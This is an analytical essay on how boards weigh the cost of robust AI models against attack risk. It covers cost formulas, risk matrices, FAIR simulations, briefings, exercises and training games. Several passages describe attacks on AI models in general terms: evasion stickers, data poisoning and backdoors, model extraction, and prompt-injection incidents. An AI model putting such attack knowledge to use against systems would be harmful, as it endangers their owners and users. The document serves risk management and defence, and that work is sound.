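Raff and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Taken literally, that could mean an extra cost of anywhere from $4,000 to $100 million. A firm that retrains every quarter pays this extra cost four times a year. The paper's equation adds the extra cost to a cost per prediction, so a firm has to divide it by the number of predictions it will make before it retrains.

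The assumption about the robust model also flatters it. The most robust of Bunzel's ten-category models was right on 93.6% of ordinary pictures but only 75.28% of attacked ones. It got about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, where the formula would predict 6.4%. If *f* is the share of attacks that fool the robust model, buying it makes sense when:

cₐp(1 − f) > cₙ(1 − p)z + training premium per prediction

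A more robust model is worth its cost only if the attacks it stops would cost more than its extra mistakes and training combined. In an example with invented figures, the bank's model screens a million payments a year, of which 1,000 are attacks. An ordinary error costs €10 and a successful attack costs €1,000. The ordinary model is 95% accurate, while the robust one is 93% accurate and costs an extra €300,000 a year to train.

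| Yearly cost | Ordinary model | Robust model that misses 7% of attacks | Robust model that misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | €499,500 | €699,300 | €699,300 |
| Successful attacks | €1,000,000 | €70,000 | €500,000 |
| Training premium | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Total | €1,499,500 | €1,069,300 | €1,499,300 |

The bank saves €430,200 if the robust model performs as assumed in the formula, but only €200 if it misses half the attacks. A director should therefore ask how the seller measured the model's resistance to attacks, and whether the test attacks resembled what a thief would do to a payment.

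### Which attacks deserve a robust model

Raff and colleagues then sorted attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows, and gave each combination one of four labels.

| Attack | Black-box access | Grey-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and extraction | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

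An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the firm has been negligent, and an "impractical" one requires the attacker to have an unreasonable amount of information. A "solvable" attack is feasible, but a firm can deal with it without a robust model. Only "realistic" attacks justify considering a robust model. Each label is based on rough values, such as "low" or "large", for the quantities in the formula. Raff and colleagues say these values are "inferred by the scenario and our judgment". The values describe an average company, and they warn that a particular company's may differ.

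A director could mistake the table for measurements. It also uses *p* in two ways. In the formula, *p* is the share of predictions that are attacks, which suits evasion. Poisoning targets the training data, so there *p* has to mean the chance that an attack happens at all. The table then multiplies a near-zero *p* by a "large" loss and puts the exposure near zero, which doesn't follow, since a 0.1% chance of losing €50 million is an exposure of €50,000. The near-zero rating for poisoning also dates from 2023, before researchers used only 250 documents to put backdoors in language models.

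To check their labels against reality, they looked at eight cases, most from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and the rest from well-known research papers. The last column gives their view of what would have been enough.

| Case | Access | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text copied from the antivirus program Cylance's list of trusted files made malware look safe | White-box | A robust model |
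| Researchers copied a translation service by sending it sentences | Black-box | None needed |
| Clearview AI exposed its code and data | White-box | Original data kept offline, with a robust model as a second defence |
| A printed patch on a hat hid the wearer from face recognition | White-box | Cropping the picture, or a person checking it |
| Researchers copied Proofpoint's spam filter | Grey-box | None needed, because other layers still worked |
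| Shanghai fraudsters passed a tax system's face check | Black-box | Fingerprints, or registering in person for a digital key |
| Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results | Black-box | None needed |
| A sound played during speech fooled a voice check | White-box | Accepting only registered devices |

The translation service shows why they doubt that stealing a model is worth the effort. The researchers copied its translation between one pair of languages, but a commercial service offers more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack about 5,000 times to cover every pair.

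Only the tax fraud is a known crime, so the cases don't show how often criminals attack AI. The remedies are also judgements made afterwards, and nobody tested them on the systems concerned. Cylance, the case that most clearly needed a robust model, conflicts with the table, because the attackers had the white-box access that the table calls impractical. They had it because antivirus companies send their product to anyone who buys it, and a buyer can take it apart. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust models help most when a firm ships its model to users or has already had its data stolen. A bank therefore has more reason to use a robust fraud model if the model runs inside its phone app than if it stays on the bank's own servers.

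### Cheaper measures

Their main practical advice is to make attacks rarer or harder by changing the system around the model. Against evasion, a firm can:

- require a credit card or other registration before anyone can use the model
- add simple written rules that an attacker can't get round by fooling the model
- retrain regularly, so that an attack stops working before it pays off
- look for odd behaviour, such as a translation customer in France who never asks for French

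They recommend differential privacy against inversion. It adds a measured amount of randomness so that nobody can learn much about any one person from a model's answers. The US Census Bureau and Google have used it. It makes the model somewhat less accurate and works worst for unusual records, so they suggest grouping rare categories. To help trace stolen data, a firm can keep its original records offline and put hidden marks in the working copy.

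Suppose the bank in the invented example holds large payments to new recipients for a day, and this cuts attacks from 1,000 a year to 100. The ordinary model's total cost falls from €1,499,500 to about €600,000. This beats the robust model's best result as long as the delay costs the bank less than about €469,000 a year in staff time and annoyed customers. With attacks now at 0.01% of payments, the bank should accept a loss of at most 0.94 points of accuracy. The robust model loses two, so it would no longer be worth buying even if training were free. The same reasoning applies to measures that limit the loss from each attack, such as a cap on payments.

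Raff and colleagues also set out a procedure for managers in governments and their suppliers, in firms that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks, and in companies whose models other firms build into their products. Each organization lists its models and the plausible attacks on each, makes the most exposed models more robust, and reduces the remaining risk by changing its processes. For Tay, that last step would have meant a person approving each update. The order is odd, since their own argument suggests changing the processes before paying for a robust model. But they don't think organizations can ignore robustness forever, because an adversarial attack may become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves.

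### Using random audits to limit the guesswork

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of *p*, the share of predictions that are attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest that a firm can put an upper limit on *p* by having experts carefully check randomly chosen predictions. They don't give the calculation, but it is standard statistics. The chance of finding no attacks in 3,000 checks is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A firm that finds none in 3,000 checks can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of its predictions. When no attacks are found, dividing three by the number of checks gives approximately this upper limit.

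For the bank in the example, 3,000 clean checks would not be enough. With the €300,000 training premium and a 7% miss rate, the robust model pays for itself once about 540 in every million payments (0.054%) are attacks. The bank would need roughly 5,600 clean checks to rule out a rate that high.

This assumes that the auditors recognise every attack they check. If they spot only half, the bank needs more than 11,000 checks, and if they spot none, no number of checks will help. The bank could estimate the share they spot by adding known attacks to the sample. It should also sample throughout the year, because a clean audit in March is little evidence that no gang will attack in June.

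Audits are almost useless against attacks that are very rare and very expensive. If one payment in a million were an attack that cost €20 million, the bank would lose an average of €20 per payment, and an audit of 3,000 payments would almost certainly find no attacks. A limit on the size of payments would protect the bank better than any audit.

### Attackers who react, and agents that act

The formula treats the number of attacks as fixed, but thieves respond to what a bank does. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models attackers who compare the cost of altering an input with what they would gain. If thieves behave like this, a robust model may reduce the number of attempts as well as their success rate, so the formula may undervalue it. This fits the evidence that attackers prefer cheap methods. In *SecPO* (2026), robust training cut an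 automated attack's success rate against one language-model agent from 81.3% to 8.8% and raised the average cost of each success from $0.88 to $34.90.

The number of attacks can also jump once somebody sells a working method, so last year's estimate no longer holds. Thieves will choose the payments worth most to them, so the average loss from an attack may rise too. The 2022 paper found that defences that treat all examples as equally important can do worse against attackers who value some examples more.

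The formula fits agents badly. A fraud model does the same task a million times, and its mistakes have roughly similar costs, but an agent may read a harmless file and then delete a customer database. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a separate loss for each job, using the customer, the task and the agent's record of actions. A person reviews an action only if the review would prevent more loss than it costs. In an invented example, an action with a 1% chance of causing a €50,000 loss has an expected loss of €500, so a €20 review that would catch most such errors is worth it. A message with a 0.1% chance of causing €1,000 of damage has an expected loss of €1, so the agent can send it unchecked.

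In a test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, this kind of control reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But no insurer has a history of claims for agents, so the losses came from rules the researchers wrote. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295, which shows that the rules looked reasonable but not that they predict real losses. The score for spotting risky jobs was only a little better than chance, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method also mainly addresses agents' own mistakes, and an attacker who knows which actions trigger a review will try to use others.

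### Colour-coded risk matrices

Many boards avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a colour-coded grid of likelihood against severity that doesn't require an estimate of *p*. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the likelier risks are the less severe ones, its rankings can be worse than random.

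A risk matrix with four cells can rate a smaller danger above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A danger with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium. A danger with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.035 for the first danger and 0.14 for the second, which is four times as much.

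For the bank, phishing is more likely than evasion but less severe, and a risk matrix might well colour both amber. If the chance of evasion rose from 1% to 3%, it would become the bigger exposure, but its colour wouldn't change if "unlikely" covered everything below 5%.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The matrix ranked the real infections sensibly, and the error Cox predicted appeared only when the researchers added made-up data points. But a single colour covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers advise using matrices for discussion, but not to determine decisions.

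The colours in a risk matrix can mislead people. In experiments reported by the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge, people preferred fixes that moved a risk from one colour to another, especially if they were highly numerate. A director with this bias would pay to turn evasion from amber to green even if the same money would remove more risk from a threat that stayed red. The group recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices didn't always work better than text.

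### Loss ranges

The best-known alternative is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). An analyst estimates ranges for how often somebody will attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success would cost. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The results show the board how likely losses of different sizes are.

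*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) simulated losses for the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. Over 10,000 runs, the average yearly loss was $92.58 million, and 5% of runs exceeded $122.03 million. The worst outcomes are suspiciously close to the average. The simulation used a type of range with a fixed maximum, so it could not produce a loss bigger than its inputs allowed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that people applying FAIR often do this, and that they also tend to treat connected risks as independent. Both habits make disasters look rarer than they are.

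Several groups have adapted FAIR to AI. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* gives the example of a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year and cause a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $250,000, but it comes from staff carelessness, not an adversarial attack. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* covers prompt injection and model inversion in suppliers' products and lists the losses to count, from fines to the cost of replacing a model, but doesn't estimate how likely the attacks are.

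Experts disagree about whether FAIR suits these attacks. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) calls it "ideal" for adversarial machine learning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that FAIR and similar methods assume human attackers whose abilities stay fairly stable, while AI is changing what attackers can do. This objection is strongest for forecasts several years ahead. For next year's budget, an analyst can widen the ranges and update them. Setting the ranges in the first place is a more basic difficulty, because *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) says that estimates of how likely a cyber loss is remain largely qualitative.

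A bank can't use counts of past incidents to work out the chance of an attack on its own model. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes nine categories of AI risk as inputs for Monte Carlo simulation, to replace coloured grids. Of 133 incidents from 2025, 61% were misuse, 27% were unreliable outputs and 5% involved the supply chain. The misuse category includes both prompt injection and deepfakes, so it combines attacks on AI with AI-enabled attacks. The figures also leave out the number of systems in use, which the bank would need to calculate a rate of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine detailed simulations, but they all cover AI-enabled attacks.

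*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) extends a standard economic model of security spending so that a firm decides how much AI to use at the same time as how much to spend on protecting it. Raff and colleagues, by contrast, compare two AI models and assume the firm will use one of them. A bank could also use less AI, for example by keeping its largest payments away from the model and having staff approve them.

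Even a rough range for the number of attacks can help a board decide what to do next. Suppose the bank in the example thinks it is equally likely to face 100 or 1,000 attacks a year. Buying the robust model would lose the bank about €407,000 if there were 100 attacks and save it about €430,000 if there were 1,000, an average gain of only about €12,000. If the bank could find out which number was right before deciding, it would buy the model only in the second case, and its average gain would be about €215,000. The information is therefore worth up to about €203,000. At an invented €20 per check, an audit of 5,600 payments would cost €112,000. Competent auditors would expect to find five or six attacks if there were 1,000 a year, and usually none or one if there were 100. The bank should therefore pay for the audit before deciding whether to buy the model.

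## Briefings, exercises and simulation games for decision-makers

A board will pay for an audit before buying a robust model only if someone has taught its directors to ask how common attacks are. Trainers mostly try to teach this judgement through written briefings, incident rehearsals and games. A good briefing can correct a factual error, and a rehearsal can show people whom to call in an emergency. Dividing a budget between defences against evasion and phishing is a separate skill, and hardly anyone has measured whether training improves it.

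### Four briefings for policymakers

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, opens with an imaginary terrorist who needs only electrical tape and good walking shoes. The terrorist sticks $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs, which makes self-driving cars mistake them for green lights and brings a city's traffic to a halt. Comiter calls the danger "serious, widespread, and already here". But in the tape experiment Comiter cites, by Eykholt and colleagues, the model classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign, not a green light, and the car was not self-driving but only carrying a phone.

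In the worst real event in Comiter's paper, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to detect a person in the road. No attacker was involved. Comiter admits the cause was unclear but treats the crash as a warning of what an attacker could achieve.

To show that attacks are practical, Comiter compares them with deepfakes, which needed advanced AI until an app let anyone make them. The comparison is a fair reply to people who think attacks are too technical for criminals, but it is weaker evidence that criminals will bother. Someone making a fake video can see at once whether it looks right and needs no access to anyone else's system, while a thief testing a bank's fraud model has to use up stolen cards.

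Comiter wants regulators to require security programmes for government AI and for high-risk private systems. Much of their content would be ordinary security, such as encrypting training data and detecting intruders. The most useful part for a director is a "suitability test" to carry out before building a system. It covers the value the system adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and whether there are alternatives. Comiter applies the test to a social network's filter for extremist posts. An attack could at worst make the filter useless, which is no worse than having no filter, and people couldn't check that many posts by hand. So the network should use the filter despite its weaknesses, and have staff audit some of the posts.

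Unlike the story about the tape, that example requires the reader to weigh an attack against its alternatives. The test still does not include a comparison with ordinary attacks, so a bank could apply it carefully to its fraud model and yet spend too little on protecting customers' logins.

Lohn also begins with a car, describing a 2019 video from the Chinese company Tencent in which its researchers made a Tesla swerve by putting a small sticker on the road. Most of the examples are demonstrations by researchers, and they cover poisoning and evasion first, then attacks that extract information. Lohn mainly advises building systems that can survive a fooled model, with backup components and people who can step in. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign altered with stickers may still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic, or if it is programmed never to cross a blind junction at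 speed. Comiter describes such stickers bringing a city to a halt, but with the safeguards Lohn describes, they might have no effect.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report on a July 2022 workshop of experts from industry, universities and government. They write that attacks had mostly happened in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting weaknesses in AI systems. They recommend managing risk throughout a system's life, sharing information about attacks, and publicly funding research and facilities to test models. The participants mostly avoided proposing sweeping new laws and saw no need to change the laws against hacking. Lohn helped to organise the workshop, as did Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's 2020 interviews, so an official who reads all three publications is hearing from overlapping groups.

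Musser and colleagues also write that the many ordinary flaws in software should not distract policymakers from acting on AI. This is reasonable advice for a government that can fund both, but a board with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on the ordinary flaws.

*Safeguarding AI*, written by Fatima for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, is the shortest of the four. It starts with model extraction and inversion, and describes no real incidents. Fatima rightly explains that black-box attacks are more realistic than white-box ones, and warns against letting fear hold back innovation. But the paper has no separate section on evasion, and it presents adversarial examples only as a way to poison a model. Fatima also suggests that large models trained on varied data may be less prone to poisoning, though the experiments with 250 documents have since weakened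 that claim. The paper's only sentence on prompt injection is about chatbots that make things up or give biased answers, so a reader wouldn't learn that attackers can use prompt injection to steal files.

| Briefing | Attacks covered first | Main advice | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter | Evasion | Compulsory security programmes for government and high-risk AI | Experiments, imagined attacks and an accident |
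| Lohn | Poisoning and evasion | Backup components and human oversight | Mostly demonstrations by researchers |
| Musser and colleagues | None in particular | Risk management, shared information and test facilities | Mostly research, some real attacks |
| Fatima | Extraction and inversion | Secure design, checks on training data, help for small firms | No real incidents |

An official who read only Comiter might worry most about tape on road signs, and one who read only Fatima might worry about stolen models. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading any of the four texts affects the decisions people make.

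### Rehearsing an incident

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency together. In June 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They had to work out how their organisations would share information and respond together to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. According to CyberScoop (2024), the participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Defense, OpenAI, IBM and Palantir. Security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

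Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco with more than 90 experts. CISA then published a playbook that covers, among other things, what the agency may do with information from companies. CISA credits about 150 specialists from the two exercises with helping to shape it.

One stated aim of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* was to find weaknesses in the incident response plans of companies and government. An exercise suits that aim because it can reveal gaps in a plan that looks complete, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the victim. But the scenario assumes the attack happens, so nobody has to judge how likely it was or whether last year's money would have done more good elsewhere. A board member taking part would have learned something about coordination but very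 little about setting priorities. The participants were also mostly specialists.

Attendance numbers and a published playbook don't show that anyone would respond better. CISA could test this by running surprise drills six months later with companies that took part and similar ones that didn't, and timing how long each takes to tell the right people.

An exercise with a different scenario could also train a board's judgement. Suppose an analyst reports that a bank's fraud model has approved 40 fraudulent transfers of suspiciously similar size, and the directors have to decide whether to switch the model off. Musser and colleagues want organisations to settle a similar question in advance. In this invented example, leaving the model on costs €10,000 an hour in fraud, while switching it off costs €60,000 an hour in delayed payments and extra staff. A director who switches it off in alarm makes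 the loss six times bigger, unless the fraudsters are about to try much larger transfers.

The person running the session could also vary the cause. In one version the thieves have learned to fool the model, and in another they have stolen customers' passwords and the model is working as well as before. The directors would then have to ask for evidence before deciding which problem they had.

### A game about security budgets

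A computer game can let people make the same budget decision many times and see the results. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which players ran a company's security for five simulated years. Jalali, Siegel and Madnick later published the study in a journal. The game covers cyberattacks in general but doesn't include attacks on AI.

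Players try to make as much profit as possible for a company that starts with no protection. They choose how much of its IT budget to spend on preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them, with up to 5% for each. They then move the game forward a year, look at the company's profits and adjust their spending. Security spending reduces profits immediately, but protection takes time to build up, so players who wait for the first attack before investing are too late.

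Five attacks hit the company in every game. On the first level, they always come at the same times and with the same force. On the second level, the timing and force of each attack are random, although the total force stays the same. Players had ten minutes on each level and could restart as often as they liked.

Jalali compared 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with 29 master's students who had none. The two groups completed 1,479 games in total. The professionals' best scores did not differ significantly from the students' on either level of the game.

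This result is less surprising given that the typical student completed 12 games on each level, while the typical professional completed about nine. Extra attempts raise a player's best score even if the player learns nothing. If every game gave a random score between 0 and 100, the best of nine would average 90 and the best of 12 about 92, a small advantage for the students.

Luck also weakens the evidence for the study's more encouraging finding, that professionals learned from playing. Jalali bases this finding mainly on the correlation between how many games the professionals played and their best score, which was 0.35 on the first level and 0.32 on the second. Some correlation would appear even without learning, because playing more games gives more chances at a lucky high score. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, but Jalali reports only the professionals'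 as statistically significant. If the students' correlations included all 29 of them, the 0.39 would also be significant under the standard test. So the study doesn't show that professionals learned more than beginners.

Jalali also ranked players by how quickly their scores improved. The professionals who improved fastest on the first level tended to rank near the bottom on the second, and Jalali concludes that their strategies failed when the attacks became random. A simpler explanation is that players who had already found a good strategy had less room to improve, so slow improvement on the second level could be a sign of success.

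The game also has its main lesson built in. Profits depend on how many of the company's 100 computer systems an attack has affected:

share of profit kept = 1 − √(affected systems ÷ 100)

In Jalali's simulation game, a company loses 10% of its profit if an attack affects one system and half if it affects 25. Jalali assumed this formula and did not fit the game to records of real attacks. Because every game includes five attacks and even a small one is expensive, spending early on protection is always wise. Players could learn from this that protection takes time to build, but not when an attack is too unlikely to justify spending on protection, which is what a board has to judge about evasion attacks.

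*Revolutionizing Board Cyber-Risk Management*, a paper on educating boards, overstates the game's findings. It cites the journal version for the claims that decision-makers underestimate the probability of cyber threats and trust off-the-shelf products too much. In the 2017 version, similar claims appear as background in the introduction. The game did not test them, since players were never asked to estimate a probability and had no off-the-shelf products to buy.

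Neither group of players was made up of non-specialist leaders, and Jalali suggests adding business experts from outside security. Other researchers have studied a wider range of players. Frey, Rashid and colleagues, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, compared managers with security experts and computer scientists in a tabletop game about computer systems that control physical equipment. Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, in *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, also used a game to study how different groups make security decisions. A version of either game in which players protect a fraud model would be closer to the decision the bank's board faces.

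### Students who tried to poison a chatbot

Kakkad and colleagues tried more practical teaching with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student had 15 minutes for each of two capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player attacks a practice system and receives a secret code, the "flag", for succeeding.

In the first challenge, students typed sentences into a program that retrained after every entry, until it could sort six test sentences with at least 80% confidence. This showed them that a model can learn from whatever strangers type, but it didn't involve an attack. In the second, students had to poison a bakery's chatbot that learned from its conversations, by feeding it misleading text until it mistook the shop's best-selling cookie for something else.

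Twelve of the 15 students solved the first challenge. Nobody solved the second, though 53% of the students said 15 minutes had been enough for it. They may have failed only because the puzzle was hard or the time too short, but a board that tried the same exercise might conclude that poisoning is very difficult.

The researchers asked the students for their opinions before and after the challenges. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such puzzles were a good way to learn subjects like machine learning. Their interest in machine learning didn't change, and they became slightly less enthusiastic about the puzzles as a way to learn security. These answers measure engagement. The students didn't have to choose between defences or estimate a risk, and there was no comparison group that read about poisoning instead. The students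 had also volunteered as "security or CTF enthusiasts", and 14 of the 15 had done capture-the-flag puzzles before, so directors might react quite differently.

The same study's survey of 12 professionals is weak evidence that teaching people about security raises their concern. Kakkad and colleagues report that concern about adversarial attacks was linked to having studied cybersecurity, but their table for this result shows how relevant people thought security was to machine learning. If anything, the link in the table runs the other way, since only one of the seven who had studied cybersecurity called security "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five who hadn't.

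The result may also be due to chance. The paper gives a figure of 0.035, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that is only the probability of getting exactly this table. The standard test adds the probabilities of all tables at least as unlikely, which gives about 0.07. For privacy education, the paper reports 0.001, but its own formula gives 0.18.

### Sorting demonstrations from crimes

Advisers who want real examples often turn to public collections such as MITRE ATLAS. Raff and colleagues discuss eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, and only one was a known crime. A reader who assumes every entry in these collections is a criminal attack will therefore overestimate how common such attacks are.

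For each entry, it helps to ask who was behind the event, whether anyone suffered a loss, and what failed. The table gives the answers for five events.

| Event | Who was behind it | Known harm | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker that made a Tesla swerve | Researchers | None | The model |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Nobody | A death | The car's AI system |
| EchoLeak | Researchers | None | The model and the application around it |
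| Theft through the Salesloft Drift chatbot | Criminals | Stolen customer data | Protection of access tokens |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Criminals | False invoices worth 500 million yuan | The face check and the link to the phone's camera |

All five could appear in a presentation about AI incidents, but only the tax fraud was a crime in which somebody fooled a model. The reader should also check what access the attackers had, since a stranger can buy a Tesla to experiment on but not a bank's private fraud model.

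Demonstrations are still useful evidence for some decisions. Fatima recommends ATLAS for finding which parts of a system are open to attack, and a successful test on a similar system is a good reason to check one's own. Crime reports are a better guide to how many attacks to expect next year.

### The case against live demonstrations

Watching a model fail could alarm decision-makers without improving their priorities, because people tend to overestimate risks that are easy to recall or that frighten them. A demonstration also leaves out most of what a director needs to know. For example, when a model labels an altered picture of a university building a triceratops, the audience can't see that the attacker had an exact copy of the model. Lohn, who created that image, warns against focusing too much on adversarial examples and neglecting other serious attacks on machine learning.

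A demonstration may be the quickest way to correct a factual error. A director who thinks an attacker must first break into the bank's network could watch somebody fool a model without touching the network. Mink and colleagues found in their interviews that a short explanation doesn't always correct such errors.

A presenter could reduce the risk of needless alarm by running the attack twice, first with an exact copy of the model and then without one. Lohn expects that a picture made to fool one image classifier would often fool others, but that making them all label it a triceratops would be harder. The audience would learn that limited access makes a precise attack harder but doesn't rule out a cruder one. The presenter could then log in to a practice account with a stolen password, to make an ordinary attack just as vivid.

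Nobody seems to have tested any of this on directors. The Carnegie Mellon students' opinions shifted after their challenges, but we would expect that if the objection were right.

### A test with two banks

A before-and-after test could show whether a briefing, exercise or game improves directors' judgement if it measured how they divide a budget and used at least two cases with different right answers. With only one case, it couldn't distinguish better judgement from a general increase in worry.

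Suppose each director has to divide a fixed sum between protecting customers' logins and protecting a fraud model. At Bank A, which keeps its model on its own servers, the yearly exposure is €450,000 from phishing and €200,000 from evasion. At Bank B, which puts the model in its phone app, the two figures are swapped. Spending the whole sum on one danger halves the exposure from it, and spending part of the sum reduces the exposure proportionally. The directors have to estimate the exposures themselves from descriptions of the banks and some past incidents.

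The table shows three possible results, with invented percentages.

| Result | Share spent on evasion at Bank A | Share spent on evasion at Bank B | Remaining exposure, both banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50% | 50% | €975,000 |
| After training that only causes alarm | 80% | 80% | €975,000 |
| After training that improves judgement | 20% | 80% | €900,000 |

The alarmed directors spend far more on defending against evasion but are no safer overall, because they lose as much safety at Bank A as they gain at Bank B. If the researchers had used only Bank B, alarm would have appeared to improve safety.

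The researchers should assign directors at random to three groups. One would read a page of facts, another would read the same page and watch a live demonstration, and the third would read it and practise on other invented banks, seeing the result of each choice. All three groups would divide budgets before and after, with new banks the second time so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory. The groups need to be compared because people may improve just by doing the task twice. The researchers should also repeat the test a few months later, since the effect of a vivid demonstration might fade faster or more slowly than the effect of practice.

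Such a test would need many more people than the Carnegie Mellon study. Suppose the directors' totals typically differ from their group's average by about €60,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a €25,000 difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 90 directors in each group, or 270 across all three. No single company has that many, but a financial regulator or an association that already trains directors could recruit them over a year of ordinary courses and offer everyone the most effective version afterwards.
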